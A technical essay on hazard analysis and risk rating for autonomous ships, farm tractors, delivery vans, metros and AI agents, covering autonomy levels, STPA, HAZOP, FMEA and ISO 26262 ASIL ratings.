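There has been some confusion about autonomy levels for ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, developed its four degrees of autonomy while reviewing which of its existing rules would work for autonomous ships. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, reports that the new code for such ships "covers four degrees of autonomy". The first degree is a crewed ship with automated decision support. The second is a remotely controlled ship with crew on board,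 and the third is a remotely controlled ship without crew. At the fourth, the ship's own systems determine its actions.

The code itself takes a different approach. The chapters of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) on definitions, approval, risk assessment and operation do not use the four degrees. They refer to "modes of operation", a term that also appears in the drafting history by IACS (2026), the association of ship classification societies. For each mode, the description has to identify:

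- which functions are autonomous or remotely operated
- which people or software perform them
- who or what supervises them
- whether each of these is on board or elsewhere
- which other systems and staff are involved

The mode can change during a voyage, and the ship's operating plan has to state when and how. A team may assess the whole ship or individual functions, but if it assesses only some, it has to consider the consequences for the rest. IMO defines a control action as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing it. These are the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000. An assessor can use them to say, for example, that software keeps the lookout while a person decides whether to turn.

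According to U.S. Coast Guard (2026), the code is non-mandatory, has been in force since 1 July 2026 and was written for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. An owner who cites "degree 4" to a flag state (the country that registers the ship) would still have to supply the function-by-function description.

The fourth degree also fits poorly with the code's requirement for human oversight. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) analyses an advanced draft of the code and questions whether any function could be completely autonomous under it. The draft defined autonomy as working without human intervention but required humans to keep oversight and control. The adopted text has the same tension, because responsible crew and remote operators "should always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions. Human takeover therefore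 stays within the scope of a risk study even when software performs every function.

### User roles and risk tiers for AI agents

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, such as searching files, sending messages or running code. Feng and colleagues proposed a five-level scale for agents in 2025 and named each level after the role left for the user:

- L1, operator: the user directs every action
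- L2, collaborator: the user and the agent plan and act together
- L3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences
- L4, approver: the agent asks only for permission in specified risky situations
- L5, observer: the user can only monitor

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses this scale to help sort a company's agents into low, medium and high risk tiers. Levels 1 and 2 correspond to low risk, 3 and 4 to medium, and 5 to high. The assessor also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on up to twelve dimensions, including the sensitivity of its data, how many people it could harm and whether its actions are reversible. Either level 5 autonomy or a score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high tier. Higher tiers come with stricter controls, such as a kill switch in the medium tier and outside validation in the high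 tier.

In practice the autonomy level has little effect on the result. TrustX also uses the average score, with 1.5 as the threshold for medium risk. But an average can only reach 1.5 if at least one score is 2 or more, and a single 2 is already enough for the medium tier, so the highest score determines the result. An L5 agent would normally score 3 on the separate autonomy dimension, so the level is mainly useful for catching inconsistent scoring.

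The examples in TrustX show that a low autonomy level does not guarantee a low risk tier. A decision support system at L1 to L2 only advises a human and has an average score of 1.42, but it is in the high tier because some such systems handle regulated medical or financial data. A code-completion tool at L1, whose suggestions have no effect until a programmer accepts them, is in the medium tier because it has session memory and may have access to confidential code. None of the seven example profiles is in the low tier.

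A single score can change an agent's tier. Liu and colleagues say that transaction agents execute purchases and payments, and place them at L3 and in the medium tier. But they score these agents 1 for authority to act, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory". Full authority to execute transactions would score 3 and put the same agents in the high tier. A reader can easily spot this discrepancy by comparing the score with what the agents do, but not from the L3 label alone.

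### The case for and against levels

ISO objects to autonomy levels for farm machinery on the grounds that an operating mode cannot by itself determine the protective measures. The objection applies well beyond farming, because a level describes how people and software divide the work but not how severe an accident would be, how fast the machine moves or who is nearby.

Two vehicles at the same autonomy level can pose very different risks. One Level 4 vehicle might be a 2.5-tonne van that parks itself at 10 km/h, and another a 40-tonne lorry on a motorway at 80 km/h. Kinetic energy rises with mass and with the square of speed, so the lorry has about 1,000 times as much as the van (16 × 64). The van may still be more likely to hit a child, because children walk through car parks. A Level 2 car on the same motorway has more in common with the lorry than the van does.

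ISO's farming standard instead applies its design principles to hazards that the team finds significant in its risk assessment, whether the function is partially automated, semi-autonomous or autonomous. The team therefore has to assess the hazards before it can decide what the standard requires. This takes longer than reading a number from a table and depends more on the team's competence.

Wendling reasonably defended the SAE scale as a convention that "could be other than it is" but is at least comprehensive and coherent, and said that people could not even have these arguments without it. Levels also expose contradictory claims. Some suppliers advertise "Level 2-plus", a term Wendling rejected. If a system does all the driving but a person must keep watching for mistakes, it is Level 2, and the study has to consider what happens if the person stops watching. A team can make this check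 in minutes, before building a prototype.

Levels therefore work well as a first pass at the scope, provided that they only add entries to the study. "Level 3" should add the handover. "Level 2" should not remove the inattentive driver, since doing so in the lane-centering analysis would have left four hazards rated B instead of D. In TrustX, likewise, an agent's level can raise its tier but not lower it.

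### A function-by-mode table

After the filter, the team needs a description with more than one dimension. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian et al., 2026) classifies 22 AI systems that help run online services by the task each performs and, separately, by what each is allowed to do. It uses the behaviour that researchers had evaluated, not the autonomy that the designers intended. Fourteen systems only advised a human, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could change the service within tight restrictions. An agent may be very good at diagnosing faults but have no permission to restart a server, and a single autonomy score would not show both facts.

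The same method works for a machine. Suppose the delivery van from the depot yard now drives itself, and its manufacturer describes it as "Level 4". It runs forward between the gate and the charging bays with nobody watching. When it reverses to the loading dock, a loader must hold down a button on a handset. If the van meets an object it cannot identify, it stops and sends a picture to a controller in the office, who can approve a route around it.

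| | Forward run | Reversing to the dock | Stopped by an unknown object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 10 km/h | 3 km/h | 5 km/h after approval |
| People nearby | Staff and visitors on foot | Loaders, often behind the van | Anybody who comes to look |
| Worst realistic injury | Death | Death, by crushing against the dock | Death |
| Steering and speed | Software | Software, while the loader holds the button | Software, on the approved path |
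| Detecting people | Software | Loader, with rear sensors as a backup | Software, after the controller checks one picture |
| Judging whether to continue | Software, from camera quality | Loader | Controller |
| Emergency stop | Automatic braking | Loader releases the button | Automatic braking |
| Restarting after a stop | Software, once the path is clear | Loader | Controller |
| Checking that the rear doors are shut | Nobody | Loader | Nobody |

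"Level 4" describes the forward run fairly well but is misleading for the dock, where safety depends mostly on the loader. Based on the table, the team should study what happens if the loader looks away, stands where the van hides a colleague, or tapes the button down to free both hands. The slowest mode is not the least severe, since a van moving at 3 km/h can crush somebody against a concrete dock.

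Each change of column is a handover and needs its own entry, as the tractor's handover at the headland does. When the van arrives at the dock, it has to wait if nobody is holding the handset. The picture may be a minute old when the controller approves a path, so the team has to decide whether the van's own sensors must confirm that the path is still clear.

The cells marked "Nobody" come from jobs that the driver used to do without instructions. On the forward run, an unlatched rear door could swing out across the footpath at head height. The team can fit a sensor that stops the van from moving with a door open, or it can make the loader responsible for checking the doors before departure and record what happens if the loader forgets.

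## Finding the hazards when nobody is directly watching

The team assessing the delivery van noticed the unlatched rear door only because it asked who used to check the door. A team that only deletes the word "driver" from a crewed machine's hazard list will miss part of what has changed.

Removing the person who directly oversees the operation eliminates some hazards, leaves others without the safeguard that person provided, and introduces new ones from whatever takes that person's place.

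### Hazards removed, left unguarded and created

Autonomous operation mostly removes hazards to the person on board. Nobody can fall from a ladder on an empty ship, breathe the dust in an empty cab or fall asleep at its wheel. De Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda point out in *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea* that safety at sea would improve even if autonomous ships had just as many accidents, because fewer people would be at risk. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines so that people do not have to go in. The team should still check whether the work has moved elsewhere, since a mechanic may have to climb the same ladder in port.

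When removing the crew removes a safeguard, the affected hazard is easy to overlook because it was already on the list. The entry "engine-room fire" is worded the same with or without a crew. It may list a smoke detector and an extinguishing system, but not the engineer who smells hot insulation before there is any smoke to detect. Similarly, a sailor who hears the lashings creak may tighten them before the cargo shifts, but nobody records that as a safeguard.

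New hazards come from communication links, changes of mode and the behaviour of people outside the machine. A link can fail just when a remote supervisor needs it. A mechanic may walk up to a truck believing it is in manual mode when it is waiting for a signal to move. Walkers may assume an empty, stationary tractor is parked and cross in front of it. The mine drone can lose its signal where there is no GPS, hit the mine's infrastructure or, in the worst case, cause a fire or explosion. At this stage the team only records a lost link as a hazard, and it designs the response later.

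### Replaying 100 ship accidents without a crew

Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017), in *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation*, estimated how the gains and losses might balance at sea. They used official investigation reports on 100 accidents, involving 119 ships, to assess whether each accident would have been more or less likely with no crew on board, and whether the consequences would have been better or worse if it had happened anyway.

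To answer the first question, they sorted the causes of each accident into 21 categories, from gaps in legislation to unsafe acts by the crew, and judged how each category would affect an uncrewed ship. To answer the second, they used a checklist and rated the consequences as worse without a crew if, for example, crew members had needed to inspect enclosed spaces, rearrange the ship's systems by hand or help people from another ship. They rated the consequences as milder if people had died or been seriously injured, or if the presence of people had limited the response.

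| Accident type | Accidents | Less likely without a crew | More likely | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 7 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Cargo damage | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 47 | 16 | 37 |

Most of the groundings involved officers who were distracted or following a poor passage plan, and a computer might avoid those errors. On balance, sailing without a crew looked slightly unfavourable for fires. Seven fires came from technical failures after poor maintenance, and an uncrewed ship has nobody to maintain its machinery during the voyage.

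The consequences were a bigger problem, because without a crew, 16 of the 24 fires and six of the nine floodings would have done more damage. Five fires would have been less harmful, because crew members had died in them or gone missing. A missing person can also delay the response, since the crew cannot smother a fire with carbon dioxide if somebody may still be in the space.

A fire on the container ship *Charlotte Maersk* in July 2010 shows how much a crew may have to do. The fire probably started when a container of an unstable chemical heated up in the sun and exploded. The crew had stowed it as the rules then allowed, so an uncrewed ship could have carried it in the same place. Crew members ran hoses to the most vulnerable spots, released carbon dioxide into the holds below and opened containers to put out small fires inside. They needed at least 24 hours, with support ships and a firefighting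 aircraft, to bring the fire under control, and the ship lost about 160 containers. Wróbel and colleagues judged that the fire would have been equally likely without a crew but more damaging. An uncrewed ship would have needed a remote firefighting system covering the entire vessel and a way to inspect closed spaces.

Other cases depended on the crew's senses. One crew corrected a problem with dangerous cargo only because somebody smelled it. People also found flooding problems that all the sensors had missed.

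The likelihood results depend heavily on Wróbel and colleagues' assumption that the control system would handle most normal conditions and detect unexpected situations in ample time. If a real system did this less well, it would prevent fewer of the 47 accidents. The checklist may be biased in the opposite direction, since it has more ways to rate the consequences as worse than as milder. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge this, and they rate only about 30% of their results as having low uncertainty. The contrast between groundings and fires is probably more reliable than the totals.

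The method also leaves out most of the hazards that uncrewed operation would create. For example, no report in the sample could describe a ship running aground because a supervisor on shore had lost the satellite link, since the ships all had crews aboard.

### The accidents that crews prevented

Investigators write accident reports only after something has gone wrong, so an engineer who tightens a leaking fuel pipe in time to prevent a fire doesn't appear in one. A what-if study of past accidents therefore includes many of the crews' mistakes but none of the accidents they prevented entirely. Wróbel and colleagues say they could not assess this part of the crew's role because data on near misses is not public.

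One shipping company opened its records to Stig Eriksen of the University of Southern Denmark, who reported the results in the shipping magazine Hansa (2021). A near miss is an incident that would have caused a loss if something had not interrupted it. Eriksen analysed 481 near misses that could have become marine accidents and found that 87% were discovered because people were present. In almost half of the fire and flooding cases, an uncrewed ship would have been less likely to stop the incident.

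Human error caused 38% of the near misses, compared with the 75% to 96% often quoted for marine accidents. Eriksen does not settle on a reason for the difference. One possibility is that crews catch many technical faults before they do damage, which would leave a higher proportion of human mistakes among accidents and make crews look worse in accident statistics than they are.

The 87% figure does not mean that an uncrewed ship would miss 87% of such incidents. People write the near-miss reports, so the reports may omit problems that automation detected and corrected by itself. An uncrewed ship would also have different equipment, and Eriksen does not expect designers simply to remove the crew from today's ships. The data comes from a single company as well.

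Eriksen's results make the expected fall in groundings and collisions less certain. In Eriksen's scenario, the ship has no crew in the open sea, but during manoeuvring and port stays people are on board, controlling it remotely or watching it continuously. Only 8% of the navigation near misses happened in the open sea, so removing the crew there would have little effect on navigational accidents. Wróbel and colleagues assumed that the ship would sail itself until the point where the master took over in the real accident. That could include coastal waters, where 32 of their 33 groundings occurred. Much of the predicted benefit therefore depends on automating the coastal part of the voyage.

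### Risk models built around a crew

A team might try to adapt an existing risk model for crewed ships instead of building a new one. Thieme, Utne and Haugen (2018), in *Assessing Ship Risk Model Applicability to Marine Autonomous Surface Ships*, tested how well this would work. They collected 64 models of collision and grounding risk published since 2005, three of which already dealt with uncrewed ships. They then worked out what an autonomous ship has to do safely and derived nine criteria from this.

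Only ten models met six or more of the criteria, and none was suitable for direct use. Hardware reliability and maintenance appeared in 24 models and software in 21, although usually only as the failure of a navigation aid. Fourteen models distinguished between operating modes. Only six included backup systems, and only six included communication between the ship and a shore base. A model that omits the shore link will give the same result however often the link fails.

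Thieme and colleagues say the ten best models could still serve as a basis for new ones. But their review covers only collisions and groundings, the accidents for which removing the crew looked most favourable, so a team could carefully adapt one of these models and still have no assessment of fire risk.

### A hazard list from the jobs of metro staff

Designers of driverless metros have used a more direct method, which is to start from what the staff do. IEC's *Railway applications* (2009), the text of IEC 62267, derives its list of hazardous situations by replacing the functions of the driver and other staff. The main groups are:

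- watching the track, where the train could hit an obstacle or a person, and possible safeguards include barriers and intrusion detectors
- supervising passengers as they get on and off, where the doors, the gap at the platform or an early start could injure somebody
- operating the train, which includes taking it out of service and noticing faults
- dealing with emergencies such as fire, derailment and evacuation, where possible safeguards include smoke detectors, video and an emergency call device

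In unattended operation, technical systems have to perform all of these functions except handling emergencies, which can also involve control centre staff.

The analysis behind the list is in IEC's *Railway applications* (2011). For each hazard, the working group recorded causes, triggers and safeguards that could compensate for the absent staff, using experience from metros in North America, Europe and Asia. The transport authority and the safety regulator decide which safeguards a particular line needs after their own risk analysis.

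IEC describes the list as a minimum and expects a specific hazard analysis for every new system. The method suits metros because their staff have well-defined duties, while a farmer's duties are much less defined. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) makes the related criticism that dividing a system into functions does not help a team find functions that are missing or unsafe as designed.

### Failure modes and guide words

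Suppose the tractor in Long Field can now drive the headlands as well, and the farmer goes home after starting it. Most teams would look for its hazards with one of two established methods.

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team goes through the machine part by part. For the front sensor, it would ask how the sensor can fail (no signal, a frozen image, a false detection), what would happen next and how anybody would know. This works well for finding single faults with serious effects. It can also reveal a lost safeguard if the team rereads the old entries. If the entry for a wheel bearing lists "operator notices vibration" as the means of detection, there is now no way to detect that the bearing is failing.

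A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from the intended behaviour instead. The team combines each aspect of that behaviour with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". "More" speed might mean that the tractor is going too fast to stop within the range of its sensors. "Other than" cultivation might prompt someone to consider a teenager riding on the cultivator. HAZOP can therefore find hazards even when no part has broken. But the team can apply the guide words only to a stated intention, and nobody specified that the farmer should smell a hot bearing. The team can also check every deviation and still miss the problem if the intended behaviour is itself unsafe.

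Both methods assume that a team can study parts or events separately and then combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018) object to this assumption in *STPA Handbook*, and one of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was meant to shut down the descent engines when sensitive sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown. The legs normally produced false signals as they unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software treated the false signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. An FMEA of the sensors, the legs and the engines might have found nothing wrong, because none of them had failed.

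### STPA and the tractor without its farmer

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas teach, is a four-step method for finding hazards in control actions and feedback as well as in failed parts.

**The team defines the losses and hazards.** The losses for the tractor could be death or injury and fire damage to crops or buildings. STPA defines a hazard more narrowly than ISO does, as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The team could start with three hazards: the moving tractor or cultivator is too close to a person, the tractor is outside its field, or a part is hot enough to set fire to the stubble. A brake failure is a possible cause of a hazard, so the team considers it later. The team then rewrites each hazard as a safety constraint, such as "the moving tractor must keep a minimum distance from people".

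The analyst draws the **control structure**, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. For the crewed tractor, the farmer is at the top, the steering and speed software is in the middle, and the tractor and cultivator are at the bottom. The farmer can start a pass, brake, lower the cultivator and stop the engine. The feedback includes the display, the view through the front and rear windows, and the machine's sounds, vibrations and smells. Another pair of arrows runs sideways between the farmer and anybody in the field. The farmer sounds the horn or waves, and the other person waves back or steps aside.

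The team now deletes the farmer from the diagram and finds a new place for every arrow that began or ended there.

| Command or feedback | With the farmer in the cab | With the cab empty |
|---|---|---|
| Start a pass | Farmer, after looking round | Software, if the front sensors show a clear path |
| Brake for a person | Farmer, with software as a backup | Software |
| Lower the cultivator | Farmer, after checking the rear window | Software, at the end of each turn |
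| Stop the engine when something overheats | Farmer | Software, but only for the engine temperature |
| View of the cultivator | Rear window | Nobody |
| Smell and sound of a hot bearing | Farmer | Nobody |
| Warning to a walker | Horn or wave | Flashing light |
| The walker's response | Farmer sees it | Nobody |
| Restart after a blockage | Farmer, from the cab | Farmer, by phone from home |

Two of the rows are hazardous in combination. The software lowers the cultivator, but no sensor covers the area behind the tractor, so the command remains without the feedback that made it safe. The last row puts a person back in the diagram, but in a different place. If a farm worker is clearing the blockage by hand when the farmer taps "resume" at home, both are dealing with the same machine, and the farmer cannot see the worker.

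**Find the unsafe control actions.** Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four types, and the team checks each command against all of them. For the command to stop, they might be:

- Not given: the tractor does not stop for a person lying in the stubble.
- Wrongly given: the tractor stops with its hot exhaust close to dry straw.
- Wrong timing: the tractor brakes only when a walker is already within its stopping distance.
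- Wrong duration: the tractor stops for a walker, who goes round the back to look at the cultivator. The front sensors then show a clear path, and the tractor drives off.

The unsafe restart might not appear in an FMEA, because every part is working. It might not appear in an assessment of the crewed tractor either, because the farmer would have watched the walker go round.

**The team explains how each one could happen.** A controller acts on a process model, its internal record of the state of things, and that record may be wrong. Here the software treats "nobody in front" as "nobody near". This could happen because the tractor has no rear sensor, dust has covered the sensor, or its data arrives too late. The team also considers correct commands that have no effect, such as braking on wet grass. A resulting requirement might be that after stopping for a person, the tractor stays still until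 it has tracked that person to a safe distance or somebody beside it has confirmed that the area is clear. The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco moved again without such a check.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many others, at a lower cost. They are promoting their own method, and the handbook only summarises the comparisons, so their account may be too favourable. Thieme and colleagues provide some outside support, as they found that an STPA study of uncrewed ships met almost all of their criteria. But that study did not estimate probabilities, and the tractor's team would still have to rate each hazard after finding it.

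STPA also depends on how complete the first diagram is. If the team had not drawn smell as a feedback path, it would not have noticed that this path was lost when the farmer was removed from the diagram. The diagram of the crewed machine should therefore be based on watching the work as well as on the manual. An analyst could ride in the cab for a day and note each time the farmer looks round, listens, slows down or gets out.

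### Harm from a system that works as designed

The tractor could kill the person lying in the stubble without any fault. If the designers built its sensors to recognise people standing or walking, the sensors could miss someone lying down and still work as designed. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, addresses this type of problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It complements ISO 26262, which covers electrical and electronic malfunctions. Neither standard applies to a tractor in a field, but the same reasoning does.

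ISO 21448 distinguishes a weakness in the design from the situation that exposes it, which it calls a triggering condition. The weakness might be a camera that works poorly in glare, and the triggering condition a low sun behind a pedestrian. The standard also sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can redesign the system for the known hazardous situations or restrict its use. They must search for the unknown ones through analysis and testing, and can never be sure they have found them all.

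A person on the machine may catch an unknown situation in time, as a driver would with the construction worker in yellow. If a paraglider landed in Long Field and the canopy came down over the pilot, the sensors would detect a low, flat sheet of fabric, which the software might classify as harmless plastic. A farmer in the cab would almost certainly stop, so the sensors' limitations would cause only a short delay, but on an uncrewed tractor they could kill the pilot.

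Wróbel, Krata and Montewka reach a similar conclusion about ships in *Towards the Development of a Risk Model for Unmanned Vessels Design*. With nobody on board to act immediately, a ship's survival after an accident depends on which scenarios its designers anticipated and perhaps on systems that people can operate from shore.

People can only help if the design lets them. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose software prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, where it would be dangerous. The software used signals such as wheel speed and the weight on the wheels to decide whether the aircraft had landed. On a very wet runway, the wheels slid over the water and the signals did not meet the software's conditions for a landing. The pilots could not activate reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. A team therefore has to ask both what the person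 could have noticed and what the controls would have allowed them to do about it.

Supervised trials can reveal some situations that the hazard analysis missed. Each time the supervisor steps in for a reason the analysis does not cover, the team can add the situation to the analysis and check whether the machine could have handled it alone. This works only if supervisors also record small interventions, including those that seemed too obvious to mention.

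### When a person still makes some of the decisions

The farmer at home still decides whether the tractor should drive over an object it cannot identify. Information passed between them can create hazards even if the tractor carries out every command correctly. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method for finding such hazards early in a design. The method treats the person and the machine as two decision-makers that each repeatedly observe, interpret, decide and act, and it concentrates on the points where information passes from one to the other.

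The analysis has five steps. The team diagrams the activities of the human and the machine, marks each point where they interact, applies a general list of failures to each point, adapts those failures to the application, and traces each failure to its causes and effects. For information from the machine, the questions include how often the output is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, and how the machine reports its own uncertainty. The team also asks whether the person will use the output as the designer intended.

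Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI system that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. In one failure, the controller cannot understand the recommendation in the time available, perhaps because the data are unusual or because small changes in the input keep changing the order. After this happens several times, the controller might ignore the system altogether or accept its advice without understanding it. Both reactions are hazards, and they need different remedies.

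The tractor's requests for help have the same weakness. If the farmer has approved thirty pictures of plastic sacks, they may only glance at the next picture and approve it out of habit. In the STPA diagram this would appear as a wrongly given "drive on" command, but the team might not identify the thirty harmless pictures as its cause. The questions from Larwood and colleagues point to that cause more directly. However, Larwood and colleagues do not offer a fixed procedure for tracing failures, and their example does not test whether the method finds hazards that STPA would miss.

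## Rating a risk when nobody can take control

Once a team has listed the hazards, it has to decide how much engineering effort each one needs. Car makers do this with ISO 26262, combining three judgements about a dangerous event into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). One of the three judgements, controllability, has usually depended on the driver.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

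The team rates each combination of a malfunction and a driving situation on three scales. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, set out the classes from the standard's 2011 edition:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
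| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of drivers or other road users can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive | (no such class) |

Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, not how often the malfunction occurs. A car that uses the motorway every day gets E4 for a steering fault there, however reliable its steering is.

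ISO provides a lookup table for the result, but a sum gives the same answers. If any of the three classes is 0, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. Otherwise the team adds the three numbers. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, and any lower total gives QM.

Suppose a fault makes a car drift slowly out of its lane at 110 km/h. The crash could kill somebody (S3), and the car is on fast roads during almost every drive (E4). If at least 99% of drivers would steer back in time, controllability is C1, and 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which gives ASIL B. If nobody can steer, controllability is C3, and the total of 10 gives ASIL D, two levels higher for the same fault, road and crash. Brewer and colleagues found the same increase from B to D for four of their five lane-centering hazards.

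The two steps are expensive. Khastgir and colleagues give the example of software unit testing, where ISO highly recommends comparing the code with its design model only from ASIL C upwards and deliberately injecting faults only at D. They also warn that the wish to keep costs down pushes the industry towards lower ratings.

The controllability scale stops at C3, so it can hide the effect of removing a driver. The rating is C3 whether a driver would avoid harm 80% of the time or there is no driver at all. Without that driver, five times as many malfunctions would end in harm, but the ASIL would not change.

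Car makers can make the most of a driver's ability to control a hazard by splitting the hazard in two. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, gives the example of a lane-keeping system. Nobody can control an extreme steering movement, even with both hands on the wheel, so a device that limits the steering force has to meet ASIL D. This device can be simple and needs no cameras. The driver deals with any gentler drift within the limit. That drift is typically rated C1 and usually ends up as QM, which implies a lower severity or exposure than in the motorway example, where C1 still gave ASIL B. According to Werling and colleagues, this split stops working from Level 3 upwards, because the driver is no longer a dependable fallback and the high requirement falls on everything that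 detects danger and reacts to it.

### An unmanned vehicle on the hard shoulder

Companies rarely publish their hazard ratings. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) is an early exception for a vehicle with nobody on board, and it includes every rating and the reason for it. The vehicle follows a maintenance vehicle along the hard shoulder of a German motorway to protect it from traffic behind. It travels at 10 km/h, with a tolerance of 2 km/h, and nobody supervises it.

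The vehicle has four modes. In Follow Mode it stays about 90 metres behind the maintenance vehicle, using its own sensors to track that vehicle and the lane markings. In Coupled Mode, used to cross the lanes where traffic joins or leaves the motorway, it closes to about 10 metres and relies mainly on motion data that the maintenance vehicle sends by radio. In Safe Halt it remains stationary. In Manual Mode a person drives it to and from the site. An operator in the maintenance vehicle chooses between the automated modes, so people still make some decisions even though nobody watches the driving.

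The team first wanted the vehicle to use the right-hand lane to get around obstacles, but dropped this because it was too difficult with the project's resources. For the remaining functions, the team derived 17 safety goals, which are top-level requirements such as "Maximum velocity must not be exceeded". Each goal has the highest rating among the situations it covers. The table shows some of those situations.

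| Malfunction | Who could avoid the harm | S + E + C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates by itself with a driver on board | The vehicle's driver, by braking | 3 + 4 + 0 | QM |
| Rolls out of Safe Halt with nobody on board | Car drivers in the next lane | 3 + 4 + 1 | B |
| Steers more sharply than its design limit | Drivers in the next lane, with difficulty | 3 + 4 + 3 | D |
| Leaves the hard shoulder while steering within the limit | Car drivers in the next lane | 3 + 4 + 1 | B |
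| Shows the crew the wrong mode | Drivers in the next lane | 2 + 4 + 1 | A |
| Fails to react to a stopped car with a person in front of it | The person, by stepping aside | 2 + 2 + 1 | QM |

The top two rows are almost directly comparable, because in both the vehicle moves when it should not. The team judged this controllable in general with a driver on board, because the driver would brake instinctively. If the vehicle is empty, safety depends on people in passing cars. The situations also differ because one is a convoy on the road and the other is a slope beside it.

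The steering ratings changed most during the project. An early version had a single goal, rated ASIL D, that the vehicle must not cross the hard shoulder markings. As a result, the sensors, control logic and steering all had to meet high requirements. The team then separated sharp from gentle steering and added a goal that limits the steering angle.

Within the limit, the vehicle drifts sideways at roughly 0.4 metres a second, so it takes 2.5 seconds to move one metre into the next lane. The team judged that following cars could easily brake or steer around it (C1). In a convoy of trucks, the truck ahead may hide the vehicle until late, which makes it harder to avoid (C2), but the team expected only a glancing contact (S2). Both cases add up to 8. Beyond the limit, the vehicle swings across the motorway in an arc towards the far guardrail, and other drivers could hardly avoid it. The total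 for this case is 10.

The ASIL D rating therefore moved to the steering limit, and the goal of staying on the hard shoulder dropped to ASIL B. This is the same split as in BMW's lane-keeping example, except that other road users now have to respond to the gentle drift. The split helps the engineers because it is much easier to prove that a wheel cannot turn past a certain angle than that a camera will always find a painted line.

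The exchange is less clearly good for other road users. Stolte and colleagues explain that when a vehicle carries nobody, controllability depends on the surrounding traffic. A C1 rating assumes that at least 99% of the drivers nearby would avoid harm, although none of them has been trained to do so or knows that the vehicle is empty. The team based its severity and controllability ratings purely on expert judgement. Its analysis also allows for motorists who speed and drive too close, so 99% may be optimistic.

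Obstacle detection was QM because of its combined ratings for severity, exposure and controllability. The team imagined a car broken down on the hard shoulder, with a person standing between it and the approaching vehicle. The team expected severe but not fatal injuries at such a low speed (S2). Obstacles appeared on the hard shoulder about once a week, and a car stopping in the gap behind the maintenance vehicle would be rarer still (E2). The person could step aside (C1).

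The total of 5 is two short of an ASIL. If the person were crouching to change a wheel and could not get away, the controllability rating would be C3 and the result ASIL A. If the injury could also be fatal, the result would be ASIL B. The vehicle's top speed is 3.3 metres a second, about 13 times the speed at which the Bureau of Indian Standards' example took account of a worker's ability to avoid harm. The vehicle still needs obstacle detection, which is one of the 17 goals, but the QM rating means that ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management in developing it.

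### Speed and open access in a delivery depot

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) applies the same procedure to delivery vans that drive themselves between washing, charging and loading bays. Sensors around the depot track everything that moves, and a central computer sends each van its path ten times a second. Each van also has its own radar and camera, which can trigger emergency braking.

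Pandey and colleagues identified eight hazardous events. All are collisions with a pedestrian and differ only in cause, such as failed brakes, a lost radio link or an emergency stop that does not work. The team derived six safety goals and rated them for three combinations of speed and access. "Slow" is below 10 mph (16 km/h) and "fast" is 10 to 25 mph (16 to 40 km/h).

| Safety goal | Slow, people kept out | Fast, people kept out | Fast, people free to walk |
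|---|---|---|---|
| The van detects obstacles and avoids them | QM | QM | B |
| The brakes work despite a single failure | QM | QM | B |
| The van cannot exceed set speed and acceleration | A | A | C |
| The radio link is robust and monitored | QM | QM | A |
| The depot's sensors detect obstacles | QM | A | C |
| An emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that depots should start with slow vans and restricted access, then raise the speed, and only later let people walk freely among fast vans. The ratings support starting this way. Speed limiting is the only goal with an ASIL in the first column, presumably because the other goals' low ratings are valid only while the vans stay slow. Those ratings also depend on keeping people out, but none of the six goals requires a fence or a locked gate.

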